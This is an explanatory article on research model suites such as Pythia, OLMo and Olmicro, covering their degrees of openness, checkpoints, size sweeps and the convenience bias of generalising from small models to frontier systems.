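# Research-purpose open model suites: what Pythia, OLMo and their successors can and cannot show about frontier AI

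## What an open model suite is and what convenience bias means

An open model suite is a family of language models, usually in several sizes, whose developers publish the training data, the training code and copies of each model saved during training, for use in research. The best-known examples are Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI published in 2023, the OLMo line, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) began in 2024, and Ai2's Olmicro of November 2026. Researchers use the suites to study how language models learn, and often they also hope to learn about frontier systems, the most capable AI systems at a given date. Frontier systems are usually closed, and companies train them with far more computing power than any fully open model has had. A model studied to learn about a different system is a surrogate, and the value of the study depends on how closely the surrogate resembles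 that system.

### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the units of the network act on one another. Training begins with random parameters. A program runs text through the model, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

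The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Pythia's models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The number of training tokens per parameter shows how long a model trained for its size. It is 25 for the largest Pythia model and about 4,300 for the smallest. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a dense model, in which every parameter helps process every token, it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For the largest Pythia model, this is 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or about 2 × 10²² operations.

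*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes two stages of training. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge from massive and varied data, and post-training refines the result for use. Many developers now add a third stage, mid-training, between the two. In *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the recipe for a recent OLMo generation starts with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of broad text. Mid-training follows on 100 billion tokens that Ai2 selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then the model trains briefly on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not yet reliably answer requests.

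Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a "thinking" model. Ai2 trains it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model is rewarded when a checker confirms its answer, such as the result of a sum. Some developers also use distillation, training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The stages can overlap. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's mid-training, so even its "base" model has been trained on some material that an older recipe would have kept for post-training.

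A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training. Pythia includes 154 of them for each model. EleutherAI also published the data order, the order in which text was used in training, so a researcher can identify exactly which text a model had been trained on at any checkpoint. In counterfactual retraining, she restarts training from a checkpoint with one property of the data changed and compares the result with the original run. Biderman and colleagues retrained models with most pronouns made feminine in the last 7% and the last 21% of training, and found that the change lowered gender bias on the test they were targeting.

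### What each degree of release permits

The conference proceedings *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describe the researcher Irene Solaiman's six-level scale of openness, from fully closed to fully open. For someone planning an experiment, three arrangements matter most.

With access through an application programming interface (API), a researcher sends text to the company's computers and gets text back. This is enough for behavioural experiments, such as measuring how often the answers are right or whether rewording a question changes them. However, the researcher cannot see inside the model, and the model may change during the study. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol for comparing model performance across languages, warns that companies can update hosted systems without notice and may hide how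 the systems split text into tokens or how they reason. The protocol therefore requires researchers to record the date, the advertised version and a digest of each response, and it excludes hosted models from the main analysis of mechanisms.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that people often call such models "open source" even though the release leaves out the training data and the training pipeline. A downloaded model does not change, so a researcher can run the same experiment on it in five years. The researcher can also record the activity inside the network, switch parts of it off, or train it further. Tse and colleagues note that some work on alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) needs this access and cannot be done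 through an API. But with only the weights, an outsider cannot search the training text for a test question, see when in training an ability appeared, or repeat the training.

A fully open model makes all of that possible because its developers release the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) places systems that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI one category lower. That definition asks for "sufficiently detailed data information" but does not require the complete data, a concession that remains contested. The difference matters a great deal for the experiments discussed here, because researchers who have only a description of a dataset cannot search the data for a test question or retrain a model on it.

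Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that missing information about how a model was built and deployed threatens the conclusions researchers draw from it, and that current closed models are, with exceptions, ill-suited to science. Their argument is strongest for claims about causes. Someone who wants to know how a particular commercial product behaves this month has to test that product, however open other models are.

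A suite needs both a range of model sizes and the training history of each model. A single model released with all its data and checkpoints shows how that model developed, but not the effect of size. To study that, a researcher needs a size sweep, a set of models that share one recipe and differ in parameter count. Meta's OPT family, by contrast, had nine sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, but as few as two checkpoints per model, according to a 2023 comparison by Biderman and colleagues.

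### Convenience bias as a sampling error

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an estimate by Bengio and colleagues, so most researchers study models they can obtain and run. A careful study of a small model can produce sound findings about that model. Convenience bias is the error of choosing models because they are easy to obtain and run, and then applying the findings to systems that differ from them.

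The idea of convenience bias comes from sampling. Trott, a cognitive scientist, uses "convenience sample" in *What "language" is a language model a model of?* for a body of text that consists of whatever was available at the time, and the term fits a collection of models equally well. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) discusses models directly. It starts from the fact that scientists cannot observe a whole population, so they observe a sample and infer the rest, which works if the sample represents the population. Psychology has long had trouble with this because English speakers from Western, industrialised countries are overrepresented among its subjects. Interpretability researchers also want to make general claims, but they study particular models, each with its own architecture, starting parameters and training data.

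Put as arithmetic, let *x* be whatever the study measures, such as accuracy on a test. The error of the general claim is then

error = (average of *x* over the models studied) − (average of *x* over the models the claim is about).

Part of this error is due to chance and shrinks as the researcher adds models. The rest comes from how the researcher selected the models. If small downloadable models differ systematically from the population in *x*, adding ten more of them will not reduce this part of the error. Sampling at random from all downloadable models will not remove it either when the claim is about closed frontier systems, because an experiment that needs weights cannot include those systems.

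Drawing a proper sample would also require defining the population, which is difficult because "large language model" has no natural lower limit. *Position* (2023), a critical paper on common claims about such models, defines them partly by their volume of training data and acknowledges that any exact threshold is arbitrary. Trott finds no clear principles for what a "representative sample" of models would be. Convenience bias is therefore hard to measure, even though it is easy to define, and in practice a critic has to argue from known differences between the surrogate and its target.

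Suppose a researcher wants to know whether language models can detect contradictions. She downloads a model with 400 million parameters because it runs on her laptop, and gives it 1,000 pairs of sentences, half of them contradictory. It labels 510 correctly, where guessing would give about 500. She publishes the result under the title "Language models cannot detect contradictions". Her measurement of this model may be sound, and using 10,000 pairs would make it more precise, but she would still have tested only one language model.

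Real papers are usually more careful than this, though generalizing from small models to large ones is common. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of how far a model's reports about itself count as evidence, uses models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It states that its data settle nothing about far larger systems, and that the field routinely applies findings from small models to frontier ones. Large commercial models can be convenience samples too. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, warns that findings in GPT-4 do not automatically carry over to LLaMA or Claude, because differences in architecture and training can produce systems that work differently despite looking similar on the surface.

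### Five defects of a convenient model

A convenient model can mislead because it is too small, its training recipe is out of date, its training data are unknown, it differs from its comparison models in several ways at once, or it comes from a single training run. These categories are a way to organise the discussion, not an established taxonomy. The problems overlap, and a suite may fix some but not others.

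The ability at issue in the contradiction study might appear only in larger models. One effect found in the Pythia models did depend on size. Biderman and colleagues asked whether models do better on questions whose key terms occur often in the training text. This correlation emerged in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more after 65,000 training steps, about 45% of the way through training, but was largely absent in smaller models. A researcher who studied only the 410-million-parameter model would have reported, correctly for that model, that term frequency hardly matters.

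An outdated training recipe is a separate problem, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* gives a sense of how much it matters. Pythia's largest model, with 12 billion parameters, scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and can take in only 2,048 tokens of text at a time. Ai2 says that Olmicro's smallest model, with 275 million parameters, answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. Ai2 is describing its own product, and the two results may come from different tests. Still, a reader might have blamed Pythia's score on its size, and a model more than forty times smaller appears to do better. The training data can be outdated too. *Who Put the I in AI?* notes that the Pile, the collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia, dates from before transcripts of AI assistants were widely available, which is a serious limit for anyone studying how assistants talk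 about themselves.

Suppose the model in the example had labelled 950 pairs correctly. If its developer keeps the training data secret, the researcher cannot tell whether the model detects contradictions or has memorised her test from a web page. Outsiders can sometimes find out indirectly. Biderman and colleagues learned that the commercial model Jurassic-1 had trained on the Pile by extracting pieces of training text through its API, then confirmed this in private correspondence. Ettinger and colleagues raise the same concern about research on RLVR, where the leading experiments start from open-weight models with undisclosed pretraining and mid-training data. If those data already included the test questions, the rewards may explain little of any improvement in scores after reinforcement learning.

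The researcher might add a second model, with 7 billion parameters and from another developer, to test the effect of size. If it scores 80%, size would explain the gap, but so would better data, longer training or a different architecture. This problem is called confounding, and it arises even between well-documented models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) compares Pythia and GPT-2 with two generations of OLMo. The OLMo models apply normalisation, a rescaling of the numbers inside the network, at a different point in each layer from the other two, and their training text also differs. If Pythia and OLMo give different results, the comparison alone therefore cannot show which of these differences is responsible. A size sweep removes much of the problem by holding the recipe constant, but only for comparisons inside the suite.

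Training starts from random parameters, so changing only the random seed (the number that generates them) produces a different model. A finding from one run may not hold in any other. Stanford researchers trained five copies of GPT-2 at each of two sizes, with a different seed for each copy, which lets others check for this. Trott compared nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models, the largest with 410 million parameters, looking for attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that attend to the immediately preceding token. The heads emerged at nearly the same time in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their location in the network varied considerably more. A claim about when such a head forms would therefore have held up better across seeds than a claim about where it is.

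## How Pythia, OLMo and Olmicro are built

### Pythia: eight sizes on the same text

Before presenting Pythia, Biderman and colleagues compared the model families then in use, including GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, against three requirements for scientific work. Public access means that anyone can download the models and that the developers trained them on public data. Training provenance means that every size trains on the same text in the same order, and that researchers can identify exactly what text a model had processed by any checkpoint. Consistency across scale means that the sizes span several orders of magnitude and share the same design decisions, which are reasonably close to common practice for large models. No existing family met all three requirements. A common shortcoming was too few checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues counted each family's checkpoints by the model with the fewest,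 because a study across sizes needs checkpoints at every size. By that count, GPT-Neo had 30 and BLOOM had eight.

Pythia has eight sizes, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. These totals are a slightly misleading guide to size because they include the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers at the start of the network and convert the result back into token probabilities at the end. EleutherAI gave each model two separate tables because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier. The tables hold most of the parameters in the smallest model, which has only about 19 million outside them, while the largest has about 11.3 billion outside them. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by total parameters, but about 600 times the size without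 the embeddings. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving the embeddings out for most analyses, and a graph of some ability against size can look different depending on which count its author used.

EleutherAI trained every size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, so the suite contains 16 models. Each trained on about 300 billion tokens. The full Pile comes to 334 billion tokens with EleutherAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the standard models never trained on roughly a tenth of it. Anyone who counts how often a fact occurs in the whole Pile will therefore include this unused text. Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count with their data loader instead.

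The deduplicated copy has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through the text about one and a half times, starting the second pass at around step 99,000 of 143,000. Researchers can study the effect of repetition by comparing checkpoints from just before and just after that point. The second pass also complicates comparisons between the two copies of the suite, because from then on the "deduplicated" models were training on repeated text. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication, contrary to several earlier papers, and no evidence that the second pass lowered benchmark scores. They suspect that the result may have more to do with how the Pile deliberately repeats some of its better sources than with duplication in general.

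At each training step, the program processes a batch of text and then adjusts the model's parameters once. For Pythia models of every size, a batch contains 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total. EleutherAI saved each model before training and after every thousandth step, which gives 144 evenly spaced checkpoints. It also saved each model after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. These ten additional checkpoints bring the total to 154 per model and cover roughly the first billion tokens of training, between the first two regular checkpoints.

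EleutherAI also published a script that reproduces the data loader, so anyone can print the contents of any batch. Suppose the 1.4-billion-parameter model fails a question about a minor historical figure at step 69,000 and answers it at step 70,000. A researcher can search the 2.1 billion tokens in between for that person's name. Since the data order is the same for every model size, she can also check whether the 410-million-parameter model had learned the answer by step 70,000. If the two models had trained on different text, she could not tell whether the smaller one had failed to learn the fact or whether the fact was missing from its training text.

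### What EleutherAI gave up for consistency

Biderman and colleagues write that they put consistency ahead of getting the best performance from each model. For example, EleutherAI used the same batch size for every model, although developers commonly believed that small models needed small batches and might otherwise fail to converge on a good solution. For models below 1 billion parameters, this batch was four to eight times the standard size, and EleutherAI reported no convergence problems. Larger batches also let more processors work at once, so the smallest model could train on 32 graphics processors instead of the four it could have used with the standard batch.

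The arrangement of the layers is another example. Pythia is a transformer, a network of stacked layers in which each layer has an attention part, which contains the attention heads, and a feedforward part, which processes each position separately. In the usual design the feedforward part works on the output of the attention part. In the parallel design both work on the same input. Leaving out normalisation, and writing *x* for the input and *y* for the output of a layer:

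usual: *h* = *x* + Attention(*x*), then *y* = *h* + Feedforward(*h*)

parallel: *y* = *x* + Attention(*x*) + Feedforward(*x*)

The parallel design makes training more efficient and was becoming common in the largest models, but the usual advice was to avoid it below 6 billion parameters because it made smaller models worse. Six of Pythia's eight sizes are smaller than that, but EleutherAI used the design in all eight. To its surprise, Pythia performed about as well as OPT at every size they compared. This is reassuring about the suite as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of parallel layers. OPT was trained on different data, and better data could have hidden a loss from Pythia's architecture.

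The Pythia models share one recipe, but some settings differ between sizes. The learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the two largest. The proportions of the network also vary, partly because EleutherAI matched several sizes to existing GPT-Neo and OPT models. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers. The 1-billion-parameter model is wider than that but has only 16 layers, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 again. These three models therefore don't form a single scale for studying where in the network a piece of knowledge sits.

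Pythia is also an English-language suite by design. EleutherAI considered multilingual text but decided against it because it knew the contents and quality of the Pile better, no multilingual dataset was as widely used, and it had no comparably broad set of multilingual tests. These reasons suit a controlled experiment, but the choice makes the suite of little use for studying how models learn several languages at once.

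### The OLMo line: current methods, fewer sizes

Biderman and colleagues say state-of-the-art performance was not necessarily a core requirement for Pythia. Ai2, by contrast, wanted OLMo models to be both fully open and competitive with their contemporaries. The first release, in 2024, focused on the 7-billion-parameter scale. Ai2's *Open Language Model* describes four variants at that scale, each trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times Pythia's total, with more than 500 checkpoints per model. The training text came from Dolma, a 3-trillion-token dataset that Ai2 published with the code that produced it.

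OLMo 2 comes in four sizes, with model names dated November 2024 for 7 and 13 billion parameters, March 2025 for 32 billion, and April 2025 for 1 billion. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2*, the 7B and 13B models trained on up to 5 trillion tokens and the 32B model on up to 6 trillion. Ai2 presents the 32B model as the first fully open model to outperform the older OpenAI models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of popular academic benchmarks. For all four sizes, Ai2 also released the models produced by successive stages of post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training and language varieties, lists and uses these models.

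OLMo 2 models have a more complicated training history than Pythia models. Base training has two stages. For the second, Ai2 started several runs from the last checkpoint of the first, each with a different random seed, and averaged the parameters of the resulting models to make the final one. It calls the separate runs "ingredients" and the average a "soup". The final 13B model has no training configuration because Ai2 produced it by averaging weights in Python code. A researcher can therefore trace an ability through the checkpoints of the first stage and then of any second-stage run, but the model that most people download is not a checkpoint from any of these runs. If its behaviour differs from that of every ingredient, the averaging caused the difference and no training text can explain it.

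Steps are also an unreliable unit for comparing Pythia with other suites, because the number of tokens per step varies between models. The checkpoint names in Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* give both steps and tokens, and step 140,000 of the first stage corresponds to 294 billion tokens. That is 2.1 million tokens per step, almost exactly the same as in Pythia. In the 7B model, a step is 4.2 million tokens, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). The paper, which studies how attention develops during training, therefore compares two Pythia models with OLMo 2 by tokens instead of steps. If its plots used steps, anything that both suites learn after the same amount of text would appear to develop twice as fast in OLMo 2 7B.

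For the beginning of training, Ai2 published a separate set of checkpoints of the 1B model, saved every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* explains that these were made after the original run, from the same starting parameters, and are not identical to that run. A finding from them about how an ability first develops therefore describes a closely related model rather than the official one. The checkpoints are also too far apart to show some early changes. If the batch size is the same as in the official run, 1,000 steps is about 2.1 billion tokens. The previous-token attention heads that Trott studied in Pythia formed after roughly 2 billion. If they form equally early in OLMo 2, one checkpoint would have random parameters and the next would already contain the heads. Pythia, by comparison, has ten checkpoints within its first billion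 tokens.

Olmo 3, from 2025, comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and its base training has three stages instead of two. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of creativity whose experiments start from the 7B base model, describes the data for each stage. The pretraining collection, Dolma 3, is mainly web pages, plus academic PDFs. Ai2 drew the text for mid-training and for the final stage, which uses long documents, from two other collections. According to Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, the documentation of a related model, the 32B model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens and can take in 65,536 at a time (32 times Pythia's limit).

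Ai2 released the whole life cycle of Olmo 3, which it calls the "model flow". According to the technical report, as quoted in Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, this includes "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency". Wolfe notes that an outsider could use these materials to retrain the models from scratch. Few outsiders could afford to, but they can restart from a checkpoint in any stage. For example, someone who suspects that mid-training on worked mathematics makes a model more verbose can go back to the end of pretraining and continue with a different data mix. This experiment isn't possible with Pythia because it has no mid-training.

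The architecture follows the same priorities. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* explains that Olmo 3 rescales its queries and keys, the lists of numbers that an attention head compares to determine which earlier tokens matter. This keeps the resulting scores from growing too large and makes long training runs more stable. Nathan Lambert announced the models in his newsletter Interconnects with the post *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* (2025), where he writes that fully open models need to be competitive, "not just replications of models that came out 6 to 12 months ago". If that is the aim, such an improvement is worth making, even though it makes the new generation harder to compare with the last.

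The OLMo suites, however, include far fewer model sizes than Pythia. With only two models, a researcher can tell whether the larger one does better, but not whether an ability improves steadily with size or jumps at some threshold. The size of the smallest model also matters. The link that Biderman and colleagues found between accuracy and the frequency of terms in the training text was largely absent in models below 2.8 billion parameters. Both Olmo 3 models are larger than that, so a study of Olmo 3 alone might find the link at both sizes and give no hint that smaller models lack it. In OLMo 2, only the 1B model could reveal its absence.

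### Olmicro and its criticisms of Pythia

On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, which it describes as bringing Pythia's approach to a newer generation of language models. The suite has models with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Park's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's technical report, lists four criticisms that Ai2 makes of Pythia. Even the 12-billion-parameter model performs at chance on MMLU and solves fewer than 5% of the school-level maths word problems in GSM8K. The models can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, are standard transformers, and were trained in a single pretraining stage.

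Ai2 has an interest in the comparison, but the last three points follow from Pythia's published specification. The low scores matter most for research on learning. If models of every size guess at random at every checkpoint, researchers can't use the results to study when or how models acquire an ability. Pythia's short context and single training stage also prevent researchers from studying some topics, such as the use of long documents or the effects of mid-training.

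Whether a standard transformer is a weakness depends on which models a researcher wants to understand. Park notes that Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 have a hybrid architecture like Olmicro's, so researchers studying them now have a closer surrogate. Pythia and Olmo 3 are still closer in architecture to systems built entirely from attention layers.

Newer models already existed, but Ai2 did not consider them a substitute, for reasons given in the technical report. Most strong small models come with final weights only, which rules out experiments that intervene in training. Google's small Gemma 3 models and Meta's small Llama 3.2 models were also distilled from larger teachers. If a model with 3 billion parameters outperforms one with 1 billion, the difference may then reflect how each was distilled as well as its size. Park lists Marin, Apertus and Olmo 3 as fully open families with good performance,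 but the smallest model in each has at least 7 billion parameters, which makes repeated pretraining experiments expensive.

### Olmicro's architecture

Four of every five layers in Olmicro are Gated DeltaNet layers, and the fifth is a full-attention layer. A full-attention layer stores information about every earlier token and can look up any of them directly, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a fixed-size summary, called its state, and updates it as each token arrives, so its memory use stays constant, but the summary cannot preserve everything in a long document. Ai2 chose the combination because its earlier model Olmo Hybrid, with three DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, learned more from the same data than a pure transformer. Ai2 calculates that the largest Olmicro model needs about 1.55 gibibytes of memory for this stored information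 when it processes 64,000 tokens, which is modest for a current graphics processor.

This is a substantial change for interpretability research. The smallest Olmicro model has attention in two of its ten layers, and the largest has it in six of its 30. In Pythia every layer has attention, including all six layers of the 70-million-parameter model. Much of the work on small models looks for attention heads with a particular function, as Trott did. In Olmicro a DeltaNet layer might perform a similar function, and analyzing its state requires different methods.

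The recurrent layers also allowed Ai2 to leave out positional encodings. Attention alone does not register the order of tokens, so most transformers add a signal that marks each position. DeltaNet layers don't need this signal because they process tokens in order. Developers often have to adjust the signal when they extend an ordinary model to longer texts, so the models before and after the extension differ in design as well as in training. Olmicro's architecture stays the same in all three stages, so a change that appears during long-context training must come from the training.

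Another decision concerns normalisation. Writing *f* for the attention or other main operation of a layer, Olmo 3 computes

*x* + Norm(*f*(*x*))

and Olmicro computes

*x* + Norm(*f*(Norm(*x*))).

The additional step protects the gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 by which Olmicro multiplies the output of its layers. A gate that starts very close to 0 or 1 is saturated and hardly responds to training. In an appendix summarised by Park, Ai2 estimates that Olmo 3's formula would saturate most of the gates in the deeper layers of the 2.7B model before training began. It also estimates that normalising the input almost eliminates the problem. Ai2 applied this step at every size, much as EleutherAI gave its smallest models the parallel layers meant for large ones.

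Olmicro is somewhat more regular in shape than Pythia. Ai2 made every attention head 128 numbers wide, whereas the width in Pythia ranges from 64 to 256. Olmicro's 450-million and 810-million-parameter models both have 15 layers, so they differ in width but not in depth. No model in the suite has fewer layers than a smaller one.

### Olmicro's training and release

EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on the same amount of text. In Olmicro the amount grows with the model, at 2,000 pretraining tokens for each parameter outside the embeddings, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest. The suite has no larger models because Ai2 had about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data, enough at that ratio for a model of about 3 billion parameters.

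The two later stages do not follow the rule. Every model receives 100 billion tokens of mid-training and another 100 billion of long-context training, which together make up about 32% of the smallest model's training tokens but less than 4% of the largest model's. If the finished 275-million-parameter model were surprisingly good at mathematics for its size, the large share of selected mathematical text in its training might be the reason. Researchers can better isolate the effect of size by comparing the models at the end of pretraining.

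Ai2 made those models suitable for the purpose by reducing the learning rate to zero at the end of each stage. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training so that the parameters can settle. A training program also keeps an optimizer state, which includes running averages of recent adjustments and influences the next ones. In Olmo 3, this state carries over between the three stages, making them one continuous run. In Olmicro, the next stage loads only the parameters and starts with a new optimizer state.

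Park explains that this separation lets researchers start a new mid-training experiment from any pretraining checkpoint. For example, they could give the same mid-training to five checkpoints from different points in the 810-million-parameter model's pretraining and see whether a longer-trained model benefits more or less from it. However, at a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, the learning rate has not yet come down, so the model is not equivalent to one whose developers had planned to stop there.

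The release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across the five sizes and three stages. Ai2 saved one every 1,000 steps, or every 5,000 steps in the long-context stage for all but the largest model. Ai2 also published the optimizer states needed to resume a run exactly, along with the data, training code, logs and its evaluation outputs. The release includes much less post-training material. Ai2 reports experiments in which it trained Olmicro models to reason about mathematics, but Park notes that the release contains neither the resulting models nor the code used to train them.

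Olmicro compares well with other models of its size. Ai2 tested it against 37 open base models on OlmoBaseEval, which covers multiple-choice questions, reading, mathematics and code. The 2.7B model averaged 56.5, against 56.7 for SmolLM3 3B, which had trained on more than twice as many tokens. However, Park reports that Olmicro falls behind Qwen2.5 3B and Falcon-H1 3B in mathematics and code. The smallest model's average of 27.4 is also useful for research, because it leaves plenty of room for scores to rise with size and training.

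### The suites compared

The table compares Pythia with OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Olmicro. B stands for billion, M for million and T for trillion.

| | Pythia | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sizes** | 8, from 70M to 12B | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 7B, 32B | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B |
| **Training tokens** | 300B for every model | Up to 5T (7B and 13B); up to 6T (32B) | 5.9T (7B) and 5.5T (32B) in pretraining | 623B to 5.27T over all stages |
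| **Training data released** | Yes, with a script that rebuilds every batch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Checkpoints** | 154 per model, ten of them between steps 1 and 512 | Both base stages, plus a separate early set for 1B | Every stage | 1,707 in total |
| **Same text, in the same order, at every size** | Yes, within each copy of the suite | No | No | No |
| **Post-trained models released** | No | Yes, at all four sizes | Yes, at both sizes | No |

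The shared data order is the only property of Pythia that no later suite reproduces, because the later suites train models of different sizes on different amounts of text. This matters most in studies that follow individual passages. A researcher testing whether larger models memorise more can choose a paragraph from the Pile and be sure that all eight standard Pythia models processed it at the same step, if they processed it at all. In Olmicro, the largest model trains on about twelve times as much pretraining text as the smallest, so she would first have to establish that both had trained on the paragraph, and then allow for how much other text each had processed since.

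## What a size sweep shows, and how far it extrapolates

Developers build size sweeps to separate the effect of size from other differences between models. But they cannot hold everything else constant at once, and what they allow to vary limits what the sweep can show.

### What has to stay the same

Some settings can be identical at every size. For example, EleutherAI used the same text and batch size throughout Pythia. An identical learning rate would be less fair, because small models generally tolerate a higher one than large models do, and part of the gap in their scores would come from how well the rate suited each size.

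Developers therefore often apply the same rule at every size instead of the same value. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 small models, using a program called the model ladder to calculate each model's learning rate and batch size with formulas from earlier research. A rule may still work better at some sizes than at others. Nathan Lambert explains in *OLMo 2 1B training lessons* that Ai2 released its 1B model months after the first OLMo 2 models because it was unsure whether the base model was good enough. The team thought it might need techniques suited to small models, including older ones that do not scale up. These techniques might have improved the 1B model, but they would have made the comparison with the 7B model less informative.

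Chance also produces differences in scores. Magnusson and colleagues trained each of their 1-billion-parameter models three times, changing the starting parameters and the data order. For some datasets, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests. If two models' scores each vary by that much, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (2 × √2). So a 3-point lead for the larger model, measured in one run of each, is weak evidence that size made a difference.

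### Why distillation spoils the comparison

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the actual next token in the text. In logit distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Meta used this method for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model released in August 2026, according to the newsletter article *Agents Leave the Cloud*. The teacher was Meta's closed flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, so outsiders cannot examine the source of much of what Glimmer learned.

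Suppose a developer distils a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same teacher, and they score 50 and 60 on a test. The gap reflects how well each size can imitate that teacher. Trained on text alone, the same two models might have scored 30 and 55. The smaller student might also have picked up an ability that normally appears only in larger models, so a researcher would underestimate the size at which it normally emerges. If the family includes the teacher, it differs from its students in training method as well as size. The small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models are hard to compare for this reason, as Park notes in *Olmicro*.

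Post-training can hide the effect of size in a similar way. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* describes a 3-billion-parameter model that performs on par in competition mathematics with models 200 to 333 times larger. It falls well behind much larger models on GPQA-Diamond, a test that requires a lot of factual knowledge. Its developers at the Chinese company Sina conclude that a small model can hold logical reasoning but not broad knowledge.

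Sina's researchers may be right, and they tested the model on programming contests held after its training ended, where it solved 123 of 128 problems on the first attempt. However, they started from an existing Alibaba model, gave it intensive post-training in several stages, and compared the result with other developers' models. A controlled test would give models of several sizes the same post-training and check whether mathematics scores level off with size while knowledge scores keep rising.

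### Size, length of training and compute

A developer also has to decide how much text to train each model on. EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on the same number of tokens, while Ai2 kept the ratio of tokens to parameters constant in Olmicro's pretraining. The table shows the consequences, with embeddings excluded and training compute calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The Olmicro figures cover only pretraining, and their parameter counts are derived from the ratio.

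| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 19 million | 300 billion | 15,900 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 248 | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 300 billion | 119 | 4.5 × 10²¹ |
| Pythia 12B | 11.3 billion | 300 billion | 26 | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Olmicro 275M | 0.21 billion | 423 billion | 2,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |
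| Olmicro 1.4B | 1.3 billion | 2.59 trillion | 2,000 | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 2.5 billion | 5.07 trillion | 2,000 | 7.7 × 10²² |

Pythia's larger models were trained on fewer tokens per parameter than its smaller ones, and the smallest had 600 times as many as the largest. A common benchmark is the "Chinchilla" ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which a 2022 study found makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Pythia 12B is slightly above that ratio, and Pythia 70M is at almost 800 times it. The smallest model had therefore probably learned most of what it could from the text, while the largest would have gained more from further training. The performance gap between them probably understates how much better a 12-billion-parameter model would be if it were trained on as many tokens per parameter as the smallest.

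Pythia isolates the effect of size when the training text stays the same, which suits studies of memorisation. A researcher who wants models with equal tokens per parameter can look for them among the checkpoints. Pythia 2.8B reached the final ratio of Pythia 12B at about step 32,000, so she could compare that checkpoint with the finished 12B model. Pythia 70M reached it at about step 240 of 143,000, when its training had hardly begun. In both cases, the smaller model's learning rate had not yet come down, while the 12B model had finished training.

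In Olmicro, the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, *N*, so compute grows with the square of the size:

compute = 6 × *N* × 2,000*N* = 12,000*N*²

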